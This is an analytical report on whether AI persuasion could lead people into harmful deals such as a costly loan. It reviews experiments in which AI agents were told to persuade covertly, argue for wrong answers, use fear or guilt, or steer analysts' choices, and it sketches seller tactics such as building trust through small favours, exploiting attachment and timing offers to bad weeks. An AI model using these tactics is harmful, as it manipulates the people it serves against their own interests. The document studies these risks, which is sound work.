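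AI can make claims very quickly in a conversation, which may explain much of the lead over human persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A customer can't check claims that quickly, but a reviewer can check them later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that AI systems had made. A lender could do a simpler check by asking new borrowers how much they will pay each year and when the payments stop. If they remember the pitch well but can't answer, the AI probably overloaded them. The lender could also give some customers only the payment schedule and the main terms, and see whether they understood the loan better and signed less often.

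### Trust and attachment

Many customers don't check claims because they trust whoever makes them. In the example with 100 deals, suppose the customer thinks the agent is either honest, and praises only good deals, or a shill that praises every deal. They should act on its praise if they are at least 4/7 (about 57%) sure that it is honest. At 4/7, they think a bad deal has a 3/7 chance of being praised, the same as in the imprecise test. If the agent is a shill, they sign every deal and lose an average of 0.4 points per deal.

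An agent can earn this trust with small favours. Suppose the customer starts 20% sure that the agent is honest, and assumes that a shill would give good advice on a minor purchase half the time. Each good tip doubles the odds that the agent is honest, so three tips raise the customer's confidence to 67%. But a company that planned to offer the customer a £10,000 loan later would make sure that its agent gave excellent advice about headphones every time, so the tips would be no evidence of honesty.

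Human sellers use this tactic too, but paying someone to advise a customer for months might cost more than the loan would earn. An AI companion can keep up such relationships with millions of people at once, at very little cost for each.

Attachment to an AI companion can win consent even when the customer suspects that the deal is poor, because refusing would feel bad too. A customer who knows nothing about a deal expects to lose 0.4 points by signing it. If disappointing the companion would feel as bad as losing 0.4 points, they may sign without hearing any argument for the deal. The customer is reasoning correctly, but the seller has made their situation worse. A salesperson who acts hurt creates similar pressure, but the customer may have confided in the companion every day for a year.

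Current models don't seem to apply this sort of pressure by default. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations between users and five AI models on everyday questions taken from Reddit. All but three of the 7,657 AI messages contained at least one persuasive technique, but the researchers' list of techniques includes ordinary reasoning, and appeals to logic appeared in 69% of messages. Threats appeared only in the human replies collected for comparison, and time pressure was rare or absent in the AI messages. When users asked about mental health, 53% of the models' messages contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. Such warmth may well be the right response to someone in distress, but it could also build the attachment that a seller might later use.

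Claiming authority is a poor substitute for a relationship, at least in short chats. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) scored an AI's messages for their use of logic, emotion and authority. People changed their minds less when the messages relied more on authority. The first sample had only 32 conversations, but the same pattern appeared in 750 earlier debates. The AI may have appealed to authority more when it was already failing, so the finding doesn't prove that the appeals backfired.

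A researcher could test whether trust or attachment leads customers to accept a deal by having an unfamiliar agent offer the same terms to similar customers. If far fewer accepted, that would mean the companion's relationship with its customers had led many of them to accept. Transcripts could also provide evidence, especially if the companion starts talking about the friendship when a customer hesitates.

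### Choosing whom to approach, and when

A seller who knows which customers make mistakes can profit from those mistakes without being more persuasive. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives the example of a bank that charges a fee for each dollar overdrawn. Naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect to, for instance because they mistime their bills, and gain nothing from the extra borrowing.

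Suppose half the customers are naive and the bank can't tell which. Its most profitable overdraft fee is $1 per dollar, because a higher fee would put people off the account. Naive customers pay $2 they didn't expect, which leaves them $2 worse off than without an account. If the bank can identify them, it raises their fee to $2 per dollar and drops everyone else's to zero. Naive customers are now $4 worse off than without an account, while the others are as well off as before.

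If heavy users instead overdrew because they valued the convenience, a bank that could identify them from the same data would cut their overdraft fee and charge more for the account itself, which would raise the total benefit to the bank and its customers. So the effect of targeting depends on why people behave as they do, which an outsider may struggle to discover.

Competition doesn't remove the harm in this model. Customers won't shop around to avoid a charge they don't expect to pay, so rival banks compete on the account fee and not on the overdraft fee. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that direct evidence of firms targeting naive customers is limited, though they think firms probably do.

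AI can help a seller predict who will accept a harmful deal, and it can also make targeting less necessary by lowering the cost of each approach. Suppose one person in ten will sign a bad loan and each signature earns the lender £200. A sales call is then worth £20 on average, so a lender whose staff cost £30 a call would lose money by calling everyone. It could make the campaign profitable by predicting who is likely to sign, or by using an AI that costs £1 a call and approaching everyone.

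People seem to differ a great deal in how easily they change their minds. Moore and colleagues recorded the beliefs of 84 people after each message from an AI. Of these, 44 barely changed their beliefs, while the other 40 changed them a lot early in the conversation and then partly changed back. The study concerned opinions rather than deals, and it grouped people by how they had responded, so it doesn't show that a seller could identify the persuadable half beforehand. It does suggest that a seller would do best to ask for a signature early, before people start to change back.

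An agent may also win consent by reaching someone in a bad week. Suppose a borrower would accept the £10,000 loan in only 2% of weeks, such as after a car repair or a quarrel at work. A single message has a 2% chance of arriving in such a week. If an agent writes every week for a year, the chance that at least one message arrives in a bad week is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. This assumes that bad weeks come at random and that the borrower doesn't block the agent. An agent that could read the borrower's messages or bank balance might need to write only once.

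Timing also matters after a customer signs, if they can cancel. Cheng and You describe a model by Ely that would fit a subscriber whose service will stop being worth the money at some unknown date. The subscriber grows more suspicious and will eventually cancel. The seller does best by saying nothing until the subscriber is about to leave, and then sharing bad news only some of the time. Each month without bad news then gives the subscriber a reason to stay a little longer.

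An investigator could often detect targeting from a company's records by comparing the people it contacted with the people the product suits, and by checking whether offers tended to follow job losses, missed payments or late-night conversations. Some of those customers would need a loan more than most people, so the terms matter as much as the timing. If people who have just lost a job get worse terms than their risk of default can explain, the lender is probably exploiting their situation.

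### Would a skilled persuader need a bad deal?

Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to offer something in their interest, which suggests that a very capable AI would have little use for these tactics. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate when the position carried almost no formal power. Johnson worked out swaps of the party's committee seats that gave senators seats they preferred, and he gained influence over them in return. An AI that understood what millions of people want could find far more such trades.

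One reply is that exaggerating a benefit is often easier than providing one. Defenders of the argument can answer that liars lose credibility with people they deal with repeatedly, and that most people distrust strangers. This answer is weaker for a one-time loan. The borrower may not discover the problem for years, and by then the operator could be selling under another name. Johnson could also look for a trade that suited each senator, while an operator may have only one product to sell. A loan agent, for example, can't offer a customer a better job.

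Another reply is that public health campaigns for exercise and better food offer people real benefits and often fail, while fad diets spread quickly. One defence is that many people prefer comfort today to health in 30 years, so the campaigns offer a trade they don't want. But this defence redefines "interest" as whatever people act on. In that sense, the borrower who halves all later amounts serves their own interest by giving up £17,907 for £10,000. The argument then implies only that AI will find deals people want when they sign, and some of those will be harmful.

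A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* goes further and argues that an AI needn't convince people that an action is good. It could learn their secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. Using someone's secrets against them would usually be coercion. Using their fears and desires is closer to the mechanisms above, since an AI that knew them could choose which facts to present and when.

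Binder also accepts that deals can be good for each person who signs and still be bad for everyone together. Suppose 1,000 people can each gain 10 points by trading with an AI that is seeking power, and every trade adds to the AI's power, which takes 0.02 points from each of the 1,000 people. If they all trade, each person gains 10 points but loses 20. Anyone who refuses alone gives up 10 points to avoid losing 0.02, so a persuader could get all 1,000 people to sign by telling each of them the truth about their own choice.

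## Measuring AI persuasion against skilled people

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a conversation changes someone's opinion. Their results are mainly relevant to the third of the six conditions for a harmful deal, a change in what the person believes or wants. An AI that couldn't change opinions would probably be bad at selling things too.

### How the experiments work

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation on a neutral subject. Afterwards they rate the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups.

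Suppose three groups rate the statement "Taking cash now in return for later payments is usually sensible," and each group starts with an average rating of 40. After the conversations, the averages are 54 in the AI group, 49 in the human group and 42 in the control group. Nobody tried to persuade the control group, so its two-point rise must have another cause, such as having thought about the question since the first rating. After subtracting that rise, the AI moved people by 12 points, 5 more than the humans' 7. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because participants who chose to talk to the AI might already trust it more.

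An average lead of five points could mean that the AI moved everyone five points further than the humans did, or that it moved one person in ten 50 points further and did no better with the rest. A lender would prefer the second pattern, because five extra points may not be enough to make anyone sign a loan.

The result also depends on who the human persuaders are. Many early studies used messages by online crowd workers. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that these messages can be poor, and collected messages from professional political consultants instead. Pay matters too, because persuaders with nothing to gain may not try hard. A longer chat favours whoever writes faster. What participants know can also affect the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when a notice discloses its persuasive purpose.

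### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders a good chance. Three of their four studies measured opinions on ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants came from Prolific, an online research platform, and earned about £12 an hour. They rated each policy on three scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Participants then exchanged text messages with a partner for two to ten turns, without being told whether the partner was a human or an AI.

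The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the studies of opinions, they were told to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had changed attitudes most in the 76,000-person experiment by AISI and its academic partners.

AI moved opinions further than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
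| Random laypeople | Recruited through Prolific | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about 1.5 hours of practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations, with a week to prepare | 5.9 |

If the AI's effect was similar in each comparison, the tournament winners were about 2.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople and the debaters about 3.6 points more, both less than half of the gap between laypeople and the AI.

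The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered them the same prizes as the tournament winners. The canvassers moved opinions about 7 points more than the control conversation did, while AI moved them about 13 points more. The canvassers did worse against AI than the debaters did, even though they had the most practice, possibly because they usually talk to people and the experiment required them to type.

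The debaters could win bonuses of £1,000, but before the first study they each had only about five practice conversations with real participants and got no feedback on how persuasive they had been. AI still beat them in the second study, after the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI from the first study, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

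Neither fatigue nor dropouts explains AI's lead well. The researchers found no decline in the humans' performance over a long session. About 5% of participants left after meeting a partner and before giving a final rating, which could have distorted the results, and in the first two studies people talking to humans were more likely to leave. AI stayed ahead under a standard correction that makes pessimistic assumptions about who left.

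### Speed and the number of claims

The second study also tested an AI that had to write like a human. The debaters had averaged 51 words per message and taken about 92 seconds to reply, so the researchers delayed the AI's replies to match and told it to write shorter messages. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, and the researchers corrected for this by setting a new target each day:

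target = (51 − p × M) ÷ (1 − p).

Here p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and M is the AI's average message length so far. If the AI averaged 60 words over the first half, the target for the second half would be 42 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

The coached debaters were about as persuasive as this slower AI. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's, and they felt they had learned less, by a similar margin. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell only about half as much. They also found the slower AI more human. So the limits seem to have made the AI less persuasive mainly by reducing the information it gave people, and much less by making it worse to talk to.

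Claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, fell from about 37 to about 12 under the limits. Hackenburg and colleagues compared claim density with persuasion across all the human and AI groups in the first two studies. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so if the pattern held, going from 12 claims to 37 would bring the same gain as going from 37 to about 114.

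The high R² describes a small number of group averages and can't be used to predict how one borrower will respond. The researchers also didn't vary claim density by itself, because their limits made the AI slower and its messages shorter as well as reducing the number of claims. A stronger test would compare two AIs with the same speed and message length, one that fills its messages with facts and one that develops two or three arguments.

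Confidence is another possible explanation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz in which persuaders argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the promoted answer, and quiz takers earned money for being correct. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when the persuader was human.

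Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but this difference did not clearly explain any of Claude's lead once Liu and colleagues analysed it together with four other features of the writing. The use of words such as "completely" and "totally" explained a small part of the lead. Such confident language can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model in a follow-up study, used it more often than Claude but was less persuasive. DeepSeek's overall success rate was not reliably higher than that of the humans.

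### Telling true claims from false ones

If AI persuades by supplying information, it matters whether people notice when the information is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract the claims from every message and check them against the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were much less accurate. Participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

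In the quiz, people accepted Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. This was partly because they often knew the right answer already, since people who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Honest persuasion by Claude raised that figure to 82%, a net correction of about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong. Deceptive persuasion cut it to 55%, a net loss of about 22% of the answers that would have been right. Honest persuasion was more effective, but deception still worked often enough to be profitable for a dishonest seller.

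People get better at resisting bad advice when they find out quickly that it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer questions on topics like physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. In one experiment, the final discussion was about a question the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer.

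| AI's record on the earlier questions | Gave in, after learning the right answer each time | Gave in, without learning the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers became much more wary of the AI that had misled them. Those who didn't learn the answers were no better at resisting the misleading AI than the accurate one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Someone taking out a single 15-year loan is much like the participants who didn't learn the answers. In another experiment, where participants got feedback, they accepted 83% of the advice from AI and 65% of the advice from humans.

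### Why earlier studies found a tie

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. AI's effect was larger by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

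The search by Hölbling and colleagues ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message. An AI's speed gives it no advantage in that format, because a human can spend hours on the message. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed format, model and subject together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 12 results. The same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which may mean that it was partly fitting noise.

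Some older models also performed about as well as skilled humans. In the study by Hackenburg and Ibrahim, AI messages were about as persuasive as those of the political consultants. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. The judges rated it above the humans for clarity and confidence but about equal to them for evidence and convincingness. Judging a debate is different from being the target of persuasion, so this result isn't directly comparable with the later ones.

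The later experiments combined newer models, live conversation and instructions to provide a lot of information, any of which could have helped AI outperform people. Skilled humans could match the slowed-down AI once it lost its advantages in speed and length, which suggests that the conversation format was important. It is harder to tell from these studies how much the models themselves had improved, because the formats and human rivals changed too.

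### Does AI work out what people want?

Lyndon Johnson's bargains depended on knowing what each senator wanted. An AI might persuade people in the same way, by working out what they know and value and then choosing facts to suit. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand other people's behaviour in terms of their beliefs and desires.

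The study used a game in which the persuader wants the other player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals' effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target will prefer the persuader's proposal if they learn two particular facts, but a different one if they learn everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hold back others, like the seller with the imprecise test. In half of the set-ups, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest they had to ask or guess.

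The target in the first experiment was a computer program that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values, so rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people role-played someone with assigned values, and in the third they used their own values.

| Target | Could the persuader see what the target knew and valued? | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
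|---|---|---|---|
| Program | No | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | No | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | No | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Yes | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's preferences, it did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for the human persuaders, and revealed about twice as many facts as they did, often including facts it needed to hold back.

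o3's approach worked much better on people than on the program. In the third experiment, when o3 couldn't see the targets' values, it asked fewer than one question per game and revealed about five facts. It still did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its lead in this set-up was too small to be reliable. Across both set-ups in that experiment, o3 persuaded 66% of people, but the same facts would have persuaded the program only 12% of the time. o3 may have changed how much people cared about each effect of the proposals, as well as what they knew.

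These results fit the claim-density explanation, since o3 persuaded people by giving them plenty of information and made little effort to find out what they needed to hear. The results don't show that o3 tricked people. When people in the second experiment chose differently from the program, their choice was never worse by their assigned values and was sometimes better. People also tended to volunteer what they wanted, which the program never did, so o3 had less need to ask.

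The 94% figure comes from 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because people's first choices didn't match the values they had given in a survey. When the researchers relaxed that rule, o3's improvement from 43% to 94% was not statistically reliable. o3's lead over human persuaders when both could see the target's values held up under either rule, though those persuaders were ordinary online participants. A lender that already has a customer's bank records and months of messages could give its agent a similar advantage, even if the agent isn't good at asking questions.

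### Volunteers, strangers and text

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk, whereas a customer can close the chat. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a chatbot secretly instructed to argue about universal basic income moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks of ordinary use, while one openly persuasive conversation in a survey moved them by 0.36. Basic income rarely came up naturally. An AI loan agent could raise its subject openly, but it would still have to keep people listening.

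The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. A borrower might read 37 claims from an AI and then drop the idea because their sister thinks it's a bad one. An AI companion that the borrower trusts could have the same advantage as the sister.

Speech might reduce AI's advantage, because a listener can take in only a limited number of words a minute, whoever is speaking. But earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, so humans may not gain much from being seen and heard. In their belief-tracing study, Moore and colleagues found that an AI could also persuade people in spoken conversations, but the test had 24 participants and no human persuaders for comparison.

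The chat software may also have handicapped the humans. To stop them from using AI-generated text, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A salesperson working by text would normally have prepared answers to paste in, and could then deliver far more claims in 14 minutes. If claim density is the main cause of AI's lead, this should shrink the gap. Outside researchers can check the statistics from the published data, but they can't recheck most of the claims in context. AISI doesn't share full transcripts, partly because they could help someone train a more persuasive model, and the researchers have released only 24 examples.

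None of the groups consisted of experienced salespeople or negotiators. The canvassers came closest, since they ask strangers for money. AI also beat canvassers from a fundraising firm in the donation study. But an opinion survey gives a good car dealer or divorce lawyer little chance to use their other skills, such as judging how much the other side will accept and when to stop talking.

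## Testing whether AI persuasion changes choices that cost the chooser

People lose nothing by agreeing with a statement in a survey, so a change of opinion may not lead them to take out a loan. Some researchers have therefore measured choices that require people to give something up. AI has changed such choices in several experiments, but people gave up little and rarely chose anything that was clearly bad for them.

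### Giving money and signing petitions

In the last of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or an AI that discussed a neutral subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of ten minutes. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found that such facts move people to act.

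Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p a person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The share of people who gave something was 6 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more each.

Donating up to £1 is very different from accepting a harmful deal. The donors had only just received the money, and they may have been glad to help. The canvassers were also used to asking for much more, since AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 people, about £36.50 each. Their skill at raising such sums may not show when people can give at most £1. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect on giving.

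Signing a petition costs no money, but it requires some effort and some loss of privacy. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which AI tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. People who agreed had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed these steps. After conversations that averaged seven minutes, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders.

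The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but it gained extra signatures mainly from people who did. If the same is true of loans, an agent would get most of its signatures from people already tempted by the cash, and wouldn't need to convert anyone who disliked debt.

How much a version of the AI changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it won. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and the correlation between their effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The second compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. But with only 15 combinations, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 would be hard to rule out. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which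 makes any relationship with opinion change harder to detect.

The pattern is still a reason for caution about claim density, which accounts for much of AI's lead in changing opinions. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but won the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. The most effective approach was to let the AI combine all the strategies freely. A loan agent could use growing commitments by getting a borrower to agree that money is tight, then that some cash would help, and then that they would accept a reasonable offer today.

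The petition study also offers a little evidence about the effect of higher stakes. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave people a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 and let them donate some of it to the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses. If those two groups were equal in size, 12p is about 4% of their average bonus, close to the increase of 4.9 percentage points across all participants. So people with larger bonuses resisted the AI about as well as people with smaller ones, but no one had more than £4 to lose.

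### Buying what a chatbot promotes

A purchase is closer to a deal than a donation is, because the buyer gets something in return and the seller has a reason to steer them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They expected to receive the book they picked. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

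| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

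Replacing a search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The labels and warning may have helped a little, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The comparison is imperfect because the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one.

The chatbots rarely invented facts. On average, they wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and they often added warnings or doubts about the books they weren't promoting. They almost always praised the sponsored book, so praise couldn't explain why only some conversations succeeded. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had cast doubt on the alternatives or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so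 the tactics may not have caused the choices. But a loan agent could easily use the same tactics, for example by describing bank loans in one dull sentence about paperwork and rejected applications.

It's less clear that the steering left people much worse off. After participants had chosen a book, Salvi and colleagues let them swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, and the researchers take this as a sign that persuaded readers really wanted what they had picked. But the books cost $7.40 on average, and roughly two-thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. So most people were choosing among books they valued at less than a dollar, and it may be easy to steer someone between things they hardly care about. A computer had also picked the sponsored books at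 random, so they were as likely as any others to suit the reader, whereas a real seller would promote whatever earned it the most.

The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the $1 again. In the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest apparently still preferred the book to a dollar. In the search group, the share hardly changed.

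### Harmful options and risky investments

None of the choices so far was clearly bad for the person who made it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues tested whether AI could lead people to choose harmful options, but the decisions were imaginary. They randomly assigned 233 people to talk to either a neutral AI agent or one that tried to manipulate them. Some decisions were financial and involved factors such as budgets and product quality, while others were emotional and involved problems such as low self-esteem or peer pressure. People who talked to a manipulative agent were more likely to move towards harmful options and away from the best ones.

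In a hypothetical decision, researchers set the circumstances, so they can say with some confidence which option is worse. That is much harder with real borrowers, whose debts and plans the researchers may not know. But participants lose nothing by accepting a bad product in a hypothetical, and they might compare prices if they had to spend their own money.

Akbulut and colleagues put small amounts of money at stake in a much larger test, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Across nine studies, participants gave their views on a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. They then either discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to favour one side, or read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, they faced one choice that would cost them part of a bonus and another that required only a commitment in principle. The comparison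 is demanding because the AI had to be more persuasive than one-sided written information.

| Subject | Choice that cost money | Did AI raise it more than the cards? | Commitment in principle | Did AI raise it more than the cards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Donating some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group | No reliable difference | Signing a petition | Yes |
| Finance | Investing some of a £1 bonus | Yes | Asking to see a financial adviser | No reliable difference |
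| Health | Giving up some of a bonus for a trial of the supplement | No reliable difference | Asking to see a health adviser | No reliable difference |

The AI therefore reliably changed only one of the three choices that cost money. In that test, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then keep their £1 bonus or invest some of it in the same mix. The researchers told them that a replay of past markets would double the investment, leave it unchanged or halve it. If those outcomes were equally likely, £1 would become about £1.17 on average, so investing wasn't obviously a mistake. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds were fictional and nobody's money had gone into them. They had ruled out causing real harm on ethical grounds.

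The study also tested whether manipulation helps by comparing two versions of the AI with the same hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative tactics, and the other was told not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the other version's. In the finance studies, the two versions did not differ reliably in how many people invested their bonus, which suggests that a ban on manipulative tactics might not stop a sales agent from getting people's money. In the health studies, however, the manipulative version got more people to change sides than either the cards or the other version did.

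Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A regulator, or a lender operating in several countries, therefore couldn't assume that an agent tested in one country would behave the same way in another.

### Wrong answers that cost money

In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, people lost pay whenever Claude 3.5 Sonnet talked them out of a right answer. Accuracy fell by 15 points when Claude argued for wrong answers, or about one and a half questions in a ten-question quiz, compared with about 8 points when humans did the persuading. In the follow-up study, which included questions about finance, DeepSeek v3 cut accuracy from 75% to 58%. The quiz takers lost this money even though the researchers had told them that their partner's input might not be helpful.

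Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and they followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Someone who takes out only one loan can't learn from earlier advice in this way.

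Giving a wrong answer still differs from accepting a bad deal. Claude didn't offer anything in return, and the rules banned quiz takers from looking up the answers, whereas a borrower can search for a bank's rates or ask a friend. Liu and colleagues also point out that people have few personal reasons to defend their quiz answers, so it may be easier to change their minds about trivia than about something that matters to them.

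### Experts deciding for someone else

Some harmful deals depend on an adviser or official who loses nothing if the deal goes wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on people in a similar position. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to work out whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They made four decisions about how to analyse the data, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

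Each decision had two defensible options. For example, the analysts could measure a farm's success by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make an honest case and to change its recommendation if the data clearly contradicted it.

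Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that, across four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts therefore chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. Analysts who had already taken a side often switched if the agent disagreed. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

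These analysts may not have made a mistake, since accepting the agent's suggestion saves time and loses little if two methods are equally good. A better test of harm is whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate of its effects. The agent's preference made such a recommendation 23 percentage points more likely, but with only 50 analysts the difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which also fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

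Still, several reasonable choices about method can together change the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's favoured methods alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right in 61% of cases. An adviser assessing the £10,000 loan might find interest rates of 10% and 15% equally defensible for a particular borrower. Signing would cost the borrower about £1,400 at 10%, but gain them about £1,200 at 15%. If the adviser lets an AI agent choose the rate, the agent in effect decides whether the loan is judged a good deal, even if it never mentions the loan's merits.

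### What a test of harmful deals would need

These experiments leave out much of what makes the loan dangerous. The bonuses were only £1 in the donation and investment tests and no more than £4 in the petition study. Nobody signed a contract lasting months or years. Any loss came almost immediately, so the experiments couldn't test whether AI exploits present bias.

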